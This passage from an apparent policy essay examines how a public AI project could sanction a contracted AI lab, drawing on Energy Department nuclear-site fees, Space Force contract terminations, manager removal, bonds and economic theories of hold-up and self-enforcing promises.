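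But the scoring system let high marks in other areas offset a serious failure. In 2012 trespassers broke into Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The operator's score for operations fell to "Satisfactory" for two years, but high marks elsewhere kept its overall rating at "Good" and its payment above half the available amount. GAO also found that only 24 per cent of the comments in the 2016 evaluations covered costs, often without figures, so an operator could overspend without much effect on its rating.

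The pattern suggests that officials punish failures everyone can see and are lenient about the rest. Brookhaven's operator earned good ratings for years while the reactor pool leaked. For an AI project, this would mean penalising a lab after a theft but not for the weak security that made it possible.

More recent payments are similar. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* shows most operators of nuclear weapons sites earning 89 to 92 per cent. Los Alamos earned 89 per cent even though its construction projects ran late and over budget, according to the *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) from NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that oversees nuclear weapons work. The Savannah River site's operator was rated "Very Good" overall but won only about $13 million of a possible $32 million in performance-based incentives, which depend on defined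 milestones.

The evidence comes from only one site, but it suggests that officials find it easier to withhold money when a contract specifies exactly what the contractor must do to earn it. A project could attach separate payments to dated security milestones, such as vetting everyone with access to the weights, so that the contractor could not make up for a missed milestone by delivering a very capable model.

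Fixed targets are also risky. The economist Benjamin Klein warned that one side can exploit a rigid written term by having a court enforce it (reprinted in Bolton 2019, *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*). His example was Fisher Body's contract with General Motors, which paid Fisher its variable costs plus 17.6 per cent and so rewarded it for using more labour. An AI lab paid for each completed safety test might likewise run many easy ones.

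Leaving the amount to officials avoids this problem but exposes the lab to unfair deductions. Masten explains that buyers are tempted to withhold lump-sum payments because doing so does not immediately reduce the service. The service may still suffer later. Hart and Moore argued in 2008, according to Bolton, that how well people perform can depend on whether they feel they got what the contract entitled them to. Researchers who thought a deduction unjust might do only what the contract required, and officials would struggle to notice.

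### Refusing extra years

Some Energy Department contracts let a good operator earn extra years without a new competition. Several officials and contractors told GAO that the extra years were perhaps the most valuable incentive, because a year of work brings in much more revenue than the fee. Operators earned 76 of the 83 years available to them.

Los Alamos was the main exception. When its operator failed for the fourth time to earn an extra year, the contract allowed the department to cancel all the extra years the operator had earned, and the department decided to hold a new competition. The operator also lost the chance to earn seven more years, which would have brought about $17 billion of work and up to $500 million in fees, almost nine times the fee it lost in 2014.

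Under the rule, the operator received several warnings before the heaviest penalty. But the department still needed the operator while it organised a competition, so it extended the old contract by a year. A threat to refuse extra years is credible only if the buyer can organise a competition in time, and the refusal hurts a partner less if that partner can return in a new company, as the University of California did here.

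Changing the operator did not immediately solve the safety problem either. The new operator lost nearly 45 per cent of its potential performance fee for 2019, largely because of safety problems, as Leone reported in *NNSA Cites Frustrations With Kansas City, Los Alamos in 2019 Contractor Evaluations*.

The prospect of another year of work matters most to an AI lab early in the contract. If everyone expects the next model to be decisive, a promise of work on the one after it will have little influence.

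### Moving part of the work

After the explosion, the Energy Department also took the waste work out of the Los Alamos contract and hired another contractor for it, while the old operator continued the laboratory's research and weapons work. The separate contractor for old waste earned 95 per cent of its fee in 2025, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Environmental Management Los Alamos Field Office Awards N3B 95 Percent*. That is about normal for the department, so it does not show that the cleanup improved.

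The US Space Force has made much greater use of contract terminations. Early in 2025 Major General Stephen Purdy, its acting head of acquisition, said officials had restructured or cancelled about 14 major programmes, or contracts within them, since May 2022. They typically did so because of poor performance, and held new competitions for most of the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force General Wants ‘More Aggressive’ Acquisition Reforms*. Later that year Purdy counted 16 cases: 12 terminated contracts, two cancelled programmes and two restructured ones (GovCon Wire's *Purdy* (2025)). Some of these changes also reflected new priorities, such as speed and resilience.

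The way the Space Force now buys satellites probably made this easier. Purdy and his predecessor, Frank Calvelli, favoured smaller satellites, more commercial technology and contracts as short as three years from start to launch. A buyer with many small satellites on order can cancel one contract and still receive the satellites ordered under the others, and it loses less work when each contract is short.

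The new ground control system for GPS satellites was a single large project, and ending it took much longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reported that the Pentagon canceled it in April 2026, about 15 years after it began. The system was ten years late, and its estimated cost had risen from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion. The Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* quotes an official who wanted to replace complex "all or nothing" deliveries with smaller, faster ones.

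In an AI project, testing and running finished models is relatively easy to separate, like the small satellites, while a half-finished training run is more like the ground system. The project could write separate contracts for the separable work from the start, though it would have to coordinate several companies. Suppose the lab earns a profit of 30, a fifth of it from that work, and moving the work would cost the project 3. The project could then take 6 from the lab at a tenth of what it would cost to dismiss the lab entirely. The new contractor would also gain experience that might make it a useful second source.

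Tougher terms may put off some bidders. Todd Harrison, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many established space companies hate fixed-price contracts and keep threatening not to bid. A project that could choose from only three or four labs would have to take such threats seriously.

### Removing managers

A project could reserve the right to approve the senior staff the lab assigns to it and to demand their replacement. Replacement would affect the person responsible for a failure, whereas a fee deduction falls on the lab's owners. This sanction works best for posts that several people could fill, such as head of site security. Removing a leader whom researchers admire could harm the project as much as dismissing the lab, because the researchers might leave too. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, almost the whole staff threatened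 to follow him.

Buyers often want managers to stay. In 2008 the Energy Department fined Livermore's operator almost $1.5 million because key staff had left before completing a required two years. Turnover also makes it harder to assign blame. Purdy wanted to hold the government's own programme managers to account too, but Harrison pointed out that they typically move on every two or three years, so a predecessor's decisions may have caused a failure. A project that removed a lab's manager for a security lapse might find that its own officials had approved the plan.

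### Hostages

A party can make its promises more believable by handing over what economists call a hostage, something it would hate to lose. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasts threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage, with commitments that both sides make to protect a relationship. Masten gives Williamson's example of businesses that share a brand name. Each is tempted to cut quality and rely on the others' reputation, so all of them would benefit from posting a bond that any member would forfeit for doing so. Williamson also expected less conflict when both sides have a comparable amount to lose.

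A lab could leave part of its earnings with the project until inspectors approved the lab's security. The project could promise the lab a large payment if it ended the contract without good reason. That promise would make the threat of dismissal less credible, so the project would give up some leverage to win the lab's trust.

A bond can influence a lab that gains little from the contract. In the earlier example, a lab that could earn 50 elsewhere made 55 from the project, so it would refuse an unpaid safety measure costing 10. Cutting its future fee by more than 5 would make it leave. If the project held 15 of the lab's past earnings as a bond, however, the lab would lose 20 by refusing and leaving. That is more than the measure costs, so it should do the work.

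The lab would post a cash bond only if it trusted the project to return the money. The project would be tempted to keep it, so an independent arbitrator should hold it. Some other forms of collateral have the opposite problem, because the holder would not want to carry out the threat of forfeiture.

Hostages also fail when the holder overestimates how much the giver values them, a problem Friedman discusses in *The Hostage Problem*. According to a medieval biography, the English lord John Marshal gave King Stephen his young son as a hostage in 1152, broke the agreement anyway, and boasted that he could make better sons. Stephen could not bring himself to hang the boy. The Pentagon may have misjudged Anthropic in a similar way, but unlike Stephen, it carried out its threat.

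### Promises that enforce themselves

Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, explains how written penalties and unwritten promises work together. Both sides keep an unwritten promise as long as neither could gain more by breaking it than it would lose in future business and reputation. Klein calls these conditions the self-enforcing range. Hold-up happens when events push the relationship outside it.

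In the invented example, if the lab could earn 20 elsewhere, it and the project would each lose 20 if the relationship ended. Leaving reputation aside, each should keep an unwritten promise that costs it less than 20. If the lab could earn 50 elsewhere, each side would lose only 5, so promises that cost between 5 and 20 would no longer be safe.

A hold-up can happen without dishonesty. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, disagrees with Williamson's emphasis on deceit and argues that an unforeseen change is enough if reputation is too weak to restrain the side that benefits. In Klein's account, Fisher Body's contract did not cover where new plants would be built, and Fisher used that gap to make General Motors provide half the extra capital. Similarly, a lab could promise careful testing in good faith and then find, two years later, that commercial customers would pay far more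 for the same computers.

A modest written penalty can give the lab enough reason to keep a promise when the threat of losing the relationship is too weak on its own. Suppose skipping some tests would save the lab 7 now, while losing the relationship would cost it only 5. If the project would also deduct 3 from money the lab had already earned, skipping the tests would cost the lab 8, more than the 7 it would save, so it should run them.

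Raising the price from 115 to 118 would increase the lab's loss from a break-up to 8 and reduce the project's to 2. That would give the lab more reason to keep its promises and the project less, which makes sense if the lab is more likely to be tempted to break them.

### When the fee is tiny beside the lab's other income

At Los Alamos in 2025, the largest part of the performance fee, for nuclear weapons work, was just under $10 million. Anthropic took in that much in less than an hour and a half at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A public AI project would be larger and so would pay more. The Energy Department's fees from 2006 to 2016 came to about 2 per cent of its spending on these contracts, which would be about $450 million a year for a project that spent $20 billion. That is still less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, although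 a fee matters more than this share suggests because it is mostly profit.

For such a lab, the project needs sanctions beyond the fee. If the project owned a computing cluster, it could let the lab use a small part for commercial work and withdraw that permission after a security lapse. This would immediately hurt a lab short of computers, and the project would get the capacity back.

The project could also publish the lab's security grades. The Energy Department publishes its evaluations of contractors and copies much of their content into a database that other agencies consult before they award contracts. A large commercial business makes a lab less dependent on the project, but it also gives the lab more customers who might leave over a bad grade. If a bad grade cost Anthropic 1 per cent of its revenue, or about $680 million a year, the lost revenue would exceed the entire fee.

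Officials may hesitate to publish a bad grade for a lab they chose, so independent evaluators should set the grade. The lab would probably dispute it, and the evaluators could not always publish their evidence. NNSA blacked out several passages of its Los Alamos report, and an AI project would have even more reason to withhold the details of a weakness the lab had not yet fixed.
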